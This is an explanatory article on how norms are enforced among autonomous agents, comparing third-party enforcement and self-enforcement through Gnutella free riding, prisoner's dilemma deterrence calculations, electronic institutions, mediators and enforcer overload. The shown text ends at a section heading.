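# Third-party enforcement and self-enforcement of norms among autonomous agents

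## What does it take to enforce a norm among autonomous agents?

An autonomous agent is a program, or a person acting through one, that decides for itself how to pursue its goals. When many agents interact, they usually need norms, which are shared rules about what agents ought to do. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) describe norms as "a soft constraint", meaning that agents can break them, though most will follow a norm as long as it serves their interests. Some norms require an agent to give something up, and those need enforcement. An outside authority can enforce a norm by penalising violators, or the agents can enforce it themselves by changing how they treat violators. Computer scientists and economists disagree about which kind of enforcement survives in a large population, and since 2025 researchers have been testing both on agents built from language models.

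Enforcing a norm is hardest in an open multi-agent system, where independently built agents may join and leave and nobody controls their internal workings. Gnutella, a file-sharing network that appeared in 2000, is a simple example. It had no central server, and anyone could download or write a program that followed its protocol, connect to a few known hosts and search the files on other users' computers. The network was useful only if people offered files as well as taking them, but nobody had to offer any. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) describes uploading as an inconvenience that brings the uploader no benefit, which makes it "rational" to download and share nothing.

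Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, monitored the Gnutella file-sharing network for 24 hours in August 2000 and counted 33,335 hosts. About 66% of them shared no files, and the 1% that shared the most supplied 37% of all the files available.

By June 2005 the figure had changed. In *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network*, Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie (2005) reached some 410,000 hosts that month and found that only 15% shared nothing. They guess that faster home connections had made sharing less of a burden and that the companies behind the software had encouraged it. Another study from the same period put that proportion at 68% on eDonkey, a rival network. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited*, published the same month, was more pessimistic about Gnutella and reported that the network's performance was getting worse. Gnutella is therefore good evidence that an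 unenforced norm can be violated on a huge scale, but not that it must be.

### The gain from violating

Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2009) write in *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* that the hardest norms to sustain are those that benefit everyone when all agents abide by them but still give each agent a reason to break them. Their earlier simulations of ostracism, in which agents cut a violator off from every possible partner, modelled this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents meet, and each chooses to abide by the norm or violate it without knowing the other's choice. Each cell of the payoff table lists the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

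| | Partner abides | Partner violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent abides** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent violates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its partner abides, an agent gets 3 for abiding and 5 for violating. If the partner violates, the agent gets 0 for abiding and 1 for violating. The agent does better by violating in both cases, but two agents who both reason this way end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Cheating an abiding partner also destroys value, because the agent gains 2 and the partner loses 3.

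Gnutella had thousands of players instead of two, and one free rider did little harm to any particular user. But the temptation to free ride had the same structure, and the two-player numbers make it easier to see how strong enforcement has to be.

### Observing behaviour and changing what it pays

The work of Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues assumes that enforcement requires somebody to observe how agents behave and somebody who can change the payoffs of the interaction.

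Detecting violations is not enough to enforce a norm. Hosts on Gnutella announced how many files they shared, which let Adar and Huberman count the free riders, but users could download files regardless of how many they shared. The protocol also hid which host had sent a given search, which made it very difficult to identify who was taking files.

The second requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Panther (1998) points out in *Non-Legal Sanctions*, a survey of enforcement outside the law, that a sanctioner must be able to make the wrongdoer worse off. The wrongdoer must therefore have something the sanctioner can take away or withhold. For example, a fine requires an account to debit, and a refusal to trade hurts only an agent that wants to trade again. This condition often fails in open systems. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) observe in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for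 Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* that fines may be impossible to levy on agents that can leave and return under another identity.

The kind of enforcement depends on who meets the second requirement. In third-party enforcement, a party outside the interaction can block or penalise violators. For example, a marketplace operator can suspend a seller. In self-enforcement, each agent acts against the violators that affect it. It can impose a sanction (a penalty for breaking a norm), refuse to deal with the violator, or gossip, telling other agents how the violator behaved so that they refuse too.

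Third-party enforcers and the parties themselves can each act on information from the other, so who observes a violation does not determine which kind of enforcement is taking place. If buyers report a dishonest seller and the marketplace fines the seller, that is third-party enforcement, even though the buyers did all the observing. If the marketplace only publishes a record of complaints and buyers avoid the seller because of it, the buyers are enforcing the norm themselves.

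### How much enforcement is enough

In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent with an abiding partner gets 3 by abiding. If it violates, it gets 5 and runs the risk of a sanction. Let *S* be the size of the sanction and *p* the detection probability, which is the chance that a given violation is noticed, proven and sanctioned. On average the violator then ends up with 5 − *pS*. Violating stops being worthwhile when

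5 − *pS* ≤ 3, or *pS* ≥ 2.

The 2 on the right is the gain from violating. Writing *G* for that gain in general gives the deterrence condition:

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*.

With a gain of 2 and a sanction of 10, *p* must be at least 2/10, so enforcers have to catch at least one violation in five. With a sanction of 40, they have to catch only one in twenty. A sanction of 2 deters only if enforcers catch every violation, and a smaller one fails even then. An enforcement scheme that deters violations against abiding partners also deters them against violating partners, because the gain there is only 1.

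The detection probability *p* depends on several steps, and a failure at any of them lowers it. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that assigns these steps to separate components. A detector picks out actions that a norm regulates, an evaluator decides whether the action broke the norm and what sanction fits, and an executor applies the sanction. Suppose the detector notices half of all violations, the evaluator can prove four-fifths of those, and the executor sanctions half of the proven cases. Then *p* is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, exactly the one in five that a sanction of 10 requires. If any of these rates fell further, violating the norm would become worthwhile again.

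Penalising innocent agents by mistake also weakens deterrence. If enforcers wrongly penalise an abiding agent with probability *q*, that agent faces an expected sanction of *qS*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *S* ≥ *G*. With a sanction of 10, enforcers who mistakenly penalise one abiding agent in ten must catch three violations in ten to get the same deterrence that two in ten would give without mistakes.

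The ability to take on a new identity limits the sanction *S*. An agent that can rejoin under a fresh name at a cost of 1 will never pay a fine of 10, since leaving is cheaper. Its real sanction is 1, so even certain detection cannot raise the product of detection probability and sanction to 2. Making new identities more expensive would increase the real sanction, but raising the nominal fine would not.

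Where agents enforce the norm themselves, the sanction is often just lost business. Panther measures this loss as the value of continuing with the established partner compared with the next best alternative. An agent that would earn 3 a round with its old partner but earns 1 without it loses 2 a round, so a sanction of 10 takes five rounds to accumulate. If the violator can immediately find an equally good partner, the loss is zero.

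All of this assumes that agents compare expected payoffs. Some are built to do so. Yan and colleagues cite a design in which the agent weighs what it would lose by violating a norm and how likely it is to be detected before it decides whether to comply. Other agents may misjudge both quantities, and then they respond to the enforcement they expect, which can be stronger or weaker than the actual enforcement.

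### Prevention instead of sanctions

An enforcer can sometimes make a violation impossible, so that it doesn't need sanctions that outweigh the gain from violating. This is prevention, which the technical literature calls regimentation. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues use the example of a norm that nobody may send a file larger than 100 MB over a sharing network. If all files pass through a component that rejects anything larger, the norm needs no sanctions. Without such a component, the agents can only react afterwards, for instance by refusing to deal with whoever sent the file.

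Preventing norm violations requires control over either the channel through which agents interact or the agents themselves. Some multi-agent platforms route every interaction through a trusted component that checks whether the action is permitted. This can work in an open system, but only for actions that have to pass through the component. Other platforms check an agent's code before it runs to verify that it will obey the norms. This is hard to do in an open system, where agents come from independent builders who may not share their code. Yan and colleagues also object that prevention limits agents' autonomy and usually relies on a central authority, which becomes impractical in large distributed systems.

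A sanction leaves more room for judgement. In one example from the programming language that Yan and colleagues propose, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she misses the deadline, a rule creates a fine, unless she is in an emergency. A second agent, Bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine, and if he fails, the rules call for his removal from the system. It is easy to take an emergency into account because the decision to fine Alice comes after she misses the deadline. But somebody has to carry out the sanction, and that enforcer may need to be held to the rules too.

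Adar and Huberman describe how early file-sharing systems tried, with mixed results, to prevent users from taking files without sharing any. Napster, a forerunner of Gnutella, saved each download into a folder that was open to other users by default, so that taking a file meant sharing it. Users could easily get around this, and often did. FreeNet forced its users' machines to store copies of files that passed between other people, which secured the sharing but could leave users holding bad or illegal material. Older dial-up bulletin boards refused downloads to anyone who had not uploaded something first, so users uploaded their own bad artwork or files of random text. The boards could stop users from uploading nothing, but they had no test for whether an upload was worth having.

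### Other meanings of the two terms

Both "self-enforcement" and "third-party enforcement" have rival meanings, and the literatures that use them overlap enough to cause real confusion.

In economics, "self-enforcing" describes an agreement. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) defines it as one that lasts only as long as each party believes it is better off continuing than stopping. The parties judge for themselves whether a violation has occurred, and the injured party can respond only by ending the agreement. Each party therefore weighs the gain from violating against the future benefits it would lose if it were caught, which is the deterrence condition with lost business as the sanction. Self-enforcement by agents can produce such an agreement, but it can also use means that Telser's definition leaves out, such as fines and gossip.

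Some economists use "self-enforcing" even more narrowly. Panther reserves the word "convention" for norms that hold even without sanctions, like driving on the prescribed side of the road. A driver who switches sides alone is immediately worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that violates the norm alone is better off by 2 until somebody responds.

Researchers on multi-agent systems also disagree about what these terms mean. For Yan and colleagues, self-enforcement means that an agent enforces norms on its own conduct, much as a person with a conscience does. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues use "self-enforcement" for sanctions by the victim and "third-party enforcement" for sanctions by agents not directly involved in the violation. They therefore class their own ostracism mechanism as third-party enforcement, although every agent that blocks a violator is a peer and no institution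 takes part. The table compares the terms.

| Who acts against the violator | Term as defined above | Panther | Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The violator itself | none | first-party control | none | self-enforcement |
| The victim | self-enforcement | second-party control | self-enforcement | social approach |
| Another agent in the system | self-enforcement | third-party control | third-party enforcement | social approach |
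| An institution with authority over the agents | third-party enforcement | third-party control by organizations | third-party enforcement | institutional approach |

Behavioural economists add another variant, which they call "third-party punishment", where the punisher is a bystander who is a peer of the violator and holds no office. In the best-known experiments, by Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, one student received 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a second student, who had none. A third student, the bystander, had 50 points and could spend them to punish the first student, who lost 3 points for each point spent. Bystanders gained nothing by punishing, yet about 60% of them punished students who gave away fewer than 50 points.

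The bystanders' punishment was too weak to deter selfishness. A student who gave nothing kept 50 points more than one who shared equally and lost an average of 42 to punishment, so still came out 8 points ahead. When Fehr and Fischbacher let the victim punish instead, the punishments were much harsher, and students no longer gained by giving less than half. The groups were small, with only 22 bystanders in the sharing game, and the players were students who met once and anonymously. Even so, the difference matters for any scheme that relies on uninvolved agents to penalise violators, because agents that have lost nothing themselves may be willing to punish, but not harshly enough to deter.

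## How does a third party enforce a norm?

A marketplace operator that wants sellers to ship what buyers have paid for has to find out when a parcel never left the seller, decide whether the seller broke a rule, choose a penalty and collect it. In the model that Yan and colleagues use, a detector, an evaluator and an executor do these jobs. The model comes from *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016). It also has a controller, which records sanctions and watches whether behaviour improves, and a legislator, which changes the rules if it doesn't.

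One institution can fill all five roles, or the agents can share them out among themselves.

### The enforcement cycle

The detector compares what agents do with a stored list of norms. Nardin and colleagues expect it to miss things, because systems are large, some communication is confidential and it is sometimes impossible to tell who carried out an action. The detector doesn't have to watch every event. *A Distributed Architecture for Enforcing Norms in Open MAS* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2012) adds norm enforcement to Magentix, an agent platform. Each norm lists the events that activate it, fulfil or break it, and end it, and the enforcing software subscribes only to those events.

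*Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) points out that prohibitions are harder to monitor than obligations. An agent that has met an obligation often wants others to know, as when a company shows its accounts to an auditor, so the detector can wait for proof and become suspicious if none arrives. An agent that has broken a prohibition won't send proof of it, so the detector must be able to observe everything the agent might do.

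The evaluator then decides whether the action broke the norm and what the consequence should be. In the example of Alice and Bob, Alice's three-second deadline applies once a certain value in the system rises above 5. In Yan and colleagues' run-through, that value is 20, Alice misses the deadline without being in an emergency, and the program issues a fine of 20. A multiplier of 10, stored elsewhere in the system, raises the fine to 200, which Bob has to collect.

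The right sanction can also depend on the violator's record. Yan and colleagues wrote a second program for a yoghurt-bottling plant, in which each filling station has one agent running it and another controlling its valve. If the valve agent's record becomes poor, the station agent tells it to correct its estimate of the flow. After three violations in a row, the station agent makes the valve clean itself. The agent in charge of the plant stops sending orders to a station with five violations in a row. Losing orders is a penalty, but cleaning the valve repairs a fault that a fine would not fix. Nardin and colleagues similarly distinguish sanctions that punish from those that guide an agent towards compliance. They also describe sanctions that incapacitate, such as a 30-day ban on signing new contracts, which makes some violations impossible while it lasts.

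Something still has to carry out the sanction. The program in the Alice example only produces a statement that she owes 200, so another part of the system has to read the statement and take the money. If Bob fails to take the money, the order to remove him is also only a statement, but Yan and colleagues assume that the agents' environment can act on it. If each enforcer answers to another, the chain has to end somewhere, and a component that can close an account is a convenient place to end it.

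Afterwards the controller adds the case to a store of past violations and sanctions, and tracks what the agent does next. If the record shows that Alice pays 200 every time and still misses her deadlines, the fine may be too small or three seconds too short, and the legislator can change either. Yan and colleagues left both roles out of their bottling plant for simplicity, so a human designer would have to notice such a problem there.

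### Monitoring agents and sanctioning them

*Enforceable Social Laws* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) treats the design of an enforcement system as a computational problem. A social law is a set of restrictions on what agents may do. Moshe Tennenholtz had earlier studied stable social laws, which agents follow without enforcement because nobody gains by deviating alone. Boella and van der Torre extend his problem by adding a control system that monitors agents and can sanction them. The designer then has to choose both a law and a control system, and choosing the control system raises further computational problems.

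The prisoner's dilemma shows why choosing a law and choosing a control system to enforce it are separate decisions. A law that tells agents always to abide is not stable, because an agent gains 2 more by violating it when its partner abides. Many different control systems could cancel that gain. One could check every interaction and fine violators 2, which takes 1,000 checks per 1,000 interactions. Another could check one interaction in twenty at random and fine violators 40, which takes only 50 checks but works only on agents that have 40 to lose. If agents keep just 15 in their accounts, the control system has to check at least 134 interactions in 1,000.

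Boella and van der Torre also consider checks that can miss a violation. If a check detects a violation only half the time, the control system with the fine of 15 needs 267 checks instead of 134. If checks detect violations less than about 13% of the time, the fine is too small to deter anyone, even when the control system checks every interaction.

### Electronic institutions

An electronic institution is an online environment, such as an auction house for software agents, that prevents violations by controlling what agents can do in it. Each agent has a governor, a piece of software through which it has to communicate. When an agent makes a bid, the governor checks whether an agent in that role may bid at that stage of the auction. If so, the governor passes the bid on; otherwise the bid has no effect.

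A third party can make a violation impossible when the action exists only inside the system. Noriega and colleagues compare a bank account with a cheque book. A bank can make it impossible for an account to go below zero, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, a marketplace can reject a late bid, but it can't make the seller pack the parcel.

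Some norms are also too complicated for a governor that monitors only its own agent's messages. Criado and colleagues criticise an early design of this kind because it could not express norms that bind one agent because of a message from another. For example, if sellers must ship within two days of payment, the buyer's message starts the two-day period. They describe other systems that use prevention for norms that protect the system itself and sanctions for norms that the platform cannot verify or that agents should sometimes be free to break.

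Prevention can also make some agents worse off, which gives them a reason to evade it. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, describe two companies that send AI agents to negotiate a contract. Each company chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one, and the second company can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the negotiation more efficient but shifts bargaining power to the second company. If both companies choose what is best for themselves, they use cheap models, the second company adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first company earns 4.62 and the second 3.85. The ban raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second company earns slightly less and would gain by using the tool anyway. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that such bans can encourage circumvention and are feasible only where the platform directly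 controls the tools and resources that agents use.

### Mediators

*Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) defines a mediator as a reliable entity that asks agents for the right to play on their behalf and then follows a plan fixed in advance. Agents can refuse and act for themselves, and the mediator doesn't need the power to fine or block anyone. *Mediators in position auctions* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) gives brokers and network routers as simple examples.

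In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable plan for the third party is to abide for both agents if both delegate to it, and to violate for an agent that delegates alone. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Group Dominant Strategies* works through this plan with slightly different payoffs. With the payoffs used earlier, the plan produces the following game.

| | Partner abides | Partner violates | Partner delegates |
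|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent abides** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent violates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the partner delegates, the agent gets 3 for delegating, 1 for violating and 0 for abiding on its own. When both delegate, neither can gain by withdrawing, so mutual delegation is an equilibrium. The mediator removes the incentive to violate, because an agent that violates gets only 1 against a delegating partner, compared with 5 against a partner that abides unconditionally.

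Delegating is also safe, because against a partner that abides or violates on its own, it earns the same as violating. But two agents that both violate are still in equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to delegate. If *r* is the probability that the partner delegates, delegating earns 2*r* more on average than violating. An agent should therefore delegate to a free mediator if there is any chance that its partner will too. If the mediator charges 0.5 per interaction, delegating earns more than violating only when *r* is above 0.25.

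The mediator's threat to violate is essential. If it always abided for its clients, they would be open to exploitation, because a partner would get 5 by violating and only 3 by delegating. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) ran into this problem with a mediator they trained alongside learning agents. When they trained it only to maximise the agents' total payoff, some agents refused to delegate, in some cases so that they could exploit those that did. They had to add training constraints that made delegation worthwhile for each agent.

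Monderer and Tennenholtz proved a more general result, as summarised by Ivanov and colleagues: in any symmetric game, where all players have the same options and face the same payoffs, some mediator achieves the highest possible total payoff and makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In tests by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (*CoopEval*, 2026), language-model agents also cooperated more when they could delegate to a mediator whose plan they knew in advance.

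The prisoner's dilemma is an unusually easy case, however, because the mediator only needs to know who has delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz look for a stronger stability, in which no group of agents can find a joint move that benefits all its members, whatever the agents outside the group do. Mediation achieves this in the prisoner's dilemma, but they show that in general the mediator must also see what the other agents are doing, for instance by running the router that carries their messages.

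Punishing outsiders also doesn't hurt the client in the prisoner's dilemma, because violating is the client's best reply to a partner that acts alone. In other games it can, as in the auctions for advertising positions on search engines that Ashlagi and colleagues study, where a mediator bids for several advertisers. The mediator could bid very high for its clients to punish an advertiser that doesn't use it, but the clients might then have to pay those bids. Ashlagi and colleagues consider such mediators unrealistic, so they require that a client never lose money if it reports its valuation honestly. Mediators that meet this requirement exist for many auction formats, including the one search engines used at the time, in which each winner pays the next bid below its own.

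### What a third party needs

Sanctions, governors and mediators all require some view of the interaction and some control over it, but the requirements differ.

| Design | What it has to see | What it has to control | Effect of rejoining under a new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and sanctions | Violations, and who committed them | Something it can take away afterwards, such as money or access | The agent escapes if rejoining costs less than the sanction |
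| Electronic institution | Each action before it takes effect | The channel through which agents act | None, if the rule is the same for everyone |
| Mediator | Who has delegated, and in most games what the others do | The moves of the agents that delegate | None, because the penalty falls within the same interaction |

A sanctioning authority depends most on knowing who its agents are. Noriega and colleagues call it trivial to give every participant an account and a login, but connecting the account to somebody in the physical world is much harder. That connection matters because software agents usually represent people or companies. Deleting a dishonest trading agent achieves little if its owner can quickly start another, whereas a fine on the owner still applies after the agent is replaced. Noriega and colleagues also suggest that a platform could refuse to let an agent leave until the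 agent has met its outstanding obligations. This helps only if the platform holds something the agent would lose by leaving, such as a deposit.

A third party that controls money can reward agents for abiding as well as fine them for violating, but rewards can be expensive. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would have to pay each agent 2 to cancel the gain from violating, so it would spend 4 every time both abided. A fine costs the third party nothing when nobody violates, although it still has to pay for monitoring.

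Rewards are cheaper when agents only need help agreeing on one of several acceptable norms. In an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two negotiating agents can communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format. They prefer different options, but both lose 2 if their choices don't match. A mediator promises the first agent a bonus of 6 if it uses ordinary language and the second doesn't. The first agent now does better with ordinary language whatever the second does, so the second uses it too, and the mediator never has to pay. The promise has to be credible, though, and Madmon and Tennenholtz observe that decentralised systems often have no central authority that can impose or enforce payments.

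### What agents gain from a third party

A single authority can judge similar cases consistently. Nardin and colleagues describe three neighbours, John, Joseph and Mary, who pool their solar power because a broker pays more for larger amounts. Mary neglects to have her panel serviced, it breaks down and all three get the lower price. John has had good experiences with Mary and lets the matter go. Joseph has had none and tells other people that she is unreliable. Mary's penalty therefore depends on which neighbour reacts. A single authority with one set of rules and one record of her past would reach one decision, although a mistake in its rules would affect everyone.

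Third-party enforcement can also protect victims that are too weak to punish anyone. In another example from Nardin and colleagues, an energy provider fails to supply a broker, which would normally switch providers. But no other provider in the region can supply enough energy, so the broker can only sue under its contract. A regulator doesn't have this problem because it buys nothing from the provider, and it can fine the provider between 1% and 5% of its monthly profit. Noriega and colleagues note that parties in commerce can sometimes manage without an outside enforcer, but more rarely as the stakes rise.

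A platform can enforce norms itself, so that individual agents don't have to punish violators. Criado and colleagues object to leaving enforcement to the agents because programmers then have to build every agent to detect violations and respond to them. Even if the platform provides judges, each agent has to detect that a partner has cheated and be able to argue its case. A platform that detects and sanctions violations automatically can also protect simple agents that have no information about the norms. The bystanders in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments had to spend their own money to punish, and they punished too little to deter selfishness. Agents on a platform still pay for enforcement if the operator charges them fees, but they can't avoid those fees by leaving the punishment to somebody else.

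## Why does a third party become overwhelmed as the population grows?

The first papers on the ostracism mechanism give two reasons for not relying on a third party. A central mediator that has to observe every interaction becomes a bottleneck. Agents' requests for enforcement can also overwhelm a third party that has the power to sanction, as in the control systems of Boella and van der Torre.

The ostracism papers assert that a third party becomes overwhelmed as the population grows, but do not test it. In the 2009 article by Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues, the experiments vary the number of agents, the shape of the network and the proportions of enforcers and violators, but all the enforcers are peers. Its review of earlier work no longer mentions the problem of scale. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016) similarly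 assume that a separate monitoring component may be a significant burden in a large system.

A simple model shows when the claim is true. It uses the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where the gain from violating is 2 and the sanction is 10, so enforcers have to catch at least one violation in five to deter violations.

### Checking interactions at random

Suppose that *n* agents each take part in 10 interactions a day. Every interaction involves two agents, so there are 5*n* interactions in total. An enforcer can check 1,000 of them and picks them at random. The detection probability is then

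*p* = 1,000 / 5*n* = 200 / *n*.

The probability of a check is at least 0.2 only while *n* is no more than 1,000. With 2,000 of the same agents under the same rules, the enforcer checks one interaction in ten, so a violator loses 1 on average and still comes out 1 ahead.

A mediator or governor that has to check every interaction before it takes effect reaches its limit much sooner, because 1,000 checks cover only 200 agents. With more agents than that, some interactions have to wait or go through unchecked. Waiting delays agents that follow the norm as much as those that don't.

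An enforcer could also check a random sample of interactions and block the violations it finds, without fining anybody. Alechina and colleagues analyse such a system, in which agents post content online and the enforcer only removes the bad posts it finds. If a bad post is worth κ times as much to the agent as a good one, the enforcer has to check a proportion 1 − 1/κ of all posts to remove the incentive to post bad content. In the prisoner's dilemma, violating an abiding partner's trust pays 5 and abiding pays 3, so κ is 5/3 and the enforcer has to check 40% of interactions. Its 1,000 checks would be enough for 500 agents, half as many as with a sanction of 10.

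The workload grows faster if every agent deals with every other. With one interaction a day between each pair, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 interactions a day. A population of 100 has 4,950, and 1,000 checks are just enough to deter violations. Adding one agent brings the total to 5,050, and 1,000 checks are no longer enough. With 1,000 agents there are 499,500 interactions, and the enforcer would need 99,900 checks a day. People rarely have time for so many partners, so a workload proportional to *n* is usually more realistic for them. Software agents that complete an interaction in seconds could come closer to dealing with every other agent.

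### Waiting for complaints

An enforcer can save effort by acting only when a victim complains. Let *x* be the proportion of interactions in which somebody violates the norm, and suppose that victims report every violation. The enforcer then receives 5*nx* complaints a day. It can deal with all of them up to 1,000, and above that the detection probability is

*p* = 1,000 / 5*nx* = 200 / *nx*.

Deterrence now works as long as *x* is at most 1,000/*n*. This limit is 10% of interactions in a population of 10,000, 1% in a population of 100,000 and 0.1% in a population of a million. Below 1,000 agents, the enforcer can deter violations even if every agent is violating the norm.

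The table shows what happens with 10,000 agents, who have 50,000 interactions a day.

| Interactions with a violation | Complaints a day | Detection probability | Average sanction per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

If violations occur in fewer than 10% of interactions, the average sanction is larger than the gain of 2, so violators have a reason to stop. As they stop, the enforcer receives fewer complaints and can handle a larger share of them, which gives the remaining violators an even stronger reason to stop. Above 10%, the average sanction is smaller than the gain, so more agents violate the norm, the enforcer falls further behind, and violating becomes even safer.

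The population therefore has two stable states, one in which almost all agents comply and one in which almost all violate. General violation is stable because no agent gains by complying alone. An agent gains only 1 by violating when its partner also violates, compared with 2 when its partner complies, but 1 is still five times the average sanction of 0.2.

*Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) illustrates the two states with a school class. If one child in a well-behaved class throws a spitball, the teacher can give him her full attention, and the other children learn from what happens to him. In an unruly class, the teacher is too busy breaking up a fight to deal with the spitball, so the children learn they can get away with it.

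Random inspection has no such tipping point, because its detection probability doesn't depend on how many agents violate the norm. But with 10,000 agents it would catch only 2% of violations, so as long as violations are rare, an enforcer with this capacity does better by waiting for complaints.

### What can tip a compliant population

A temporary shock can push a compliant population past the tipping point. For example, the enforcer may be out of service for a week, or a faulty software update may make many agents break the norm at once. If violations stay above the tipping point long enough for other agents to notice and change their behaviour, repairing the original fault won't restore compliance.

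As the population grows, a smaller share of faulty agents is enough to overwhelm the enforcer. In this model, the enforcer loses its deterrent effect at 5,000 complaints a day. A faulty agent that violates the norm in all 10 of its daily interactions causes about 10 complaints, so about 500 such agents are enough. They would make up 5% of a population of 10,000 but only 0.05% of a population of a million. If one agent in a thousand is faulty, a population of 10,000 has 10 faulty agents, while a population of a million has 1,000, twice the number needed to overwhelm the enforcer.

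False complaints have the same effect, since an enforcer usually has to examine a complaint to tell whether it is true. Suppose that victims in a population of 10,000 agents file 500 genuine complaints a day, and the enforcer can examine 1,000. If somebody sends another 4,500 false complaints and the enforcer chooses which to examine at random, the detection probability drops from 1 to 0.2. A program can write thousands of complaints with little computation, so an attacker could disable enforcement without ever breaking the original norm. The enforcer could require a deposit with each complaint and return it if the complaint proves justified. That would make it expensive to send many false complaints, but it would also discourage victims who have little evidence.

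### Delay

So far, the enforcer has simply ignored the complaints it has no time for. It could put them in a queue instead, so that it eventually deals with all of them. In the simplest model from queueing theory, complaints arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle. The average time between a complaint and a decision is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

If an enforcer can handle 1,000 complaints a day and receives 900, each complaint takes about 14 minutes on average to resolve, including waiting time. With 990 complaints a day, the average rises to 2.4 hours, and with 999 it reaches a full day. Because delays grow sharply near full capacity, an enforcer that looks only slightly busier than before may already be close to failing.

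If a third party can handle 1,000 complaints a day, its backlog keeps growing for as long as more than that arrive. If 1,100 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 100 a day, and after 150 days a new complaint has to wait 15 days.

Delay weakens deterrence because a violator may leave before the enforcer reaches its case. If a violator has a 10% chance of leaving each day, its average loss from a sanction of 10 imposed after 15 days is only 10 × 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or about 2.1, which is barely more than the gain from violating. With a slightly longer queue, the average loss falls below that gain, even though the enforcer still intends to punish every violation.

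The same formula gives a reason to favour large enforcers. If the population grows tenfold and the enforcer becomes ten times as fast, it can handle 10,000 complaints a day and receives 9,000. It is as busy as the enforcer with 900 complaints, but its average delay is less than a minute and a half. A large population causes delays only if the enforcer's capacity doesn't keep up.

### Overload in the economics of crime

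Economists have studied the same problem in police forces, courts and prisons. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats crime as a choice that depends on the likelihood and severity of punishment. Tabarrok (1997), in *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions*, objects that standard models of this kind represent each criminal in isolation. Rising total crime stretches police resources and congests courts, so each criminal is less likely to be punished.

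In Tabarrok's own model, people divide their time between crime and legal work, and the probability of punishment falls as total crime rises. In his example, one person in a population of 100 has a new reason to commit crime, such as a drop in legal wages, and would spend one extra hour on it if nobody else reacted. The extra crime makes punishment a little less likely for everyone, so the others commit more crime too, which gives the first person a further reason to do so. The first person ends up spending 1.98 extra hours on crime and the other 99 spend 0.99 each, for a total of about 100 hours. This is an extreme case, because Tabarrok assumes that people react almost strongly enough for crime never to settle at a stable level. With weaker reactions, the total would be smaller.

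Even two agents can overload a third party. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) starts with two agents and an authority that can investigate only one of them. The authority sees an imperfect signal of what each agent has done and investigates whichever looks worse. If both behave the same way, each has a 50% chance of being investigated.

Suppose that the authority picks a lone offender 90% of the time and that the sanction is 10. An agent that offends alone then loses 9 on average, but if both agents offend, each loses only 5. If the crime is worth 7 to each of them, each does better by doing whatever the other does. Bond and Hagerty call the outcome where both offend a crime wave. When they extend the model to more agents but keep the single investigation, the risk to each agent falls as the number of agents grows.

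Their offenders prefer the crime wave, because the harm falls on other people, whereas agents in the prisoner's dilemma all lose from general violation.

An enforcer needs far more capacity to end widespread violation than to prevent it. When all 50,000 daily interactions involve a violation, the enforcer has to handle 10,000 complaints a day, ten times its normal capacity, to offset the gain of 2 from each violation. Once agents comply again, the original capacity of 1,000 is enough. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, similarly conclude that when a policy change makes illegal trade more profitable, enforcement has more effect before the illegal market has grown than afterwards.

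A temporary increase in capacity can therefore have a lasting effect. When the governor sent state troopers to control crime in Gary, Indiana, critics objected that they could not stay forever, but Tabarrok argues that crime might remain low after they left. In his other example, New York tried cleaning graffiti off a few subway cars at a time, but vandals immediately painted them again. Cleaning nearly all the cars within a short period worked better and lasted longer. The graffiti example fits the theory but is only an anecdote, and the Gary example is a prediction.

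Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, describes how common offences can "swamp" law enforcement and keep the risk of punishment low. He compares offenders to prey animals, which are safer in large numbers. He writes that the United States responded to the crime wave of the 1960s mostly by adding punishment. It held about 300,000 prisoners in the mid-1970s and more than two million by 2005, yet crime rates were twice as high as in the 1950s and early 1960s. Kleiman accepts that imprisonment reduced crime, but thinks the reduction was small for such a large increase in the number of prisoners.

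### Letting capacity grow with the population

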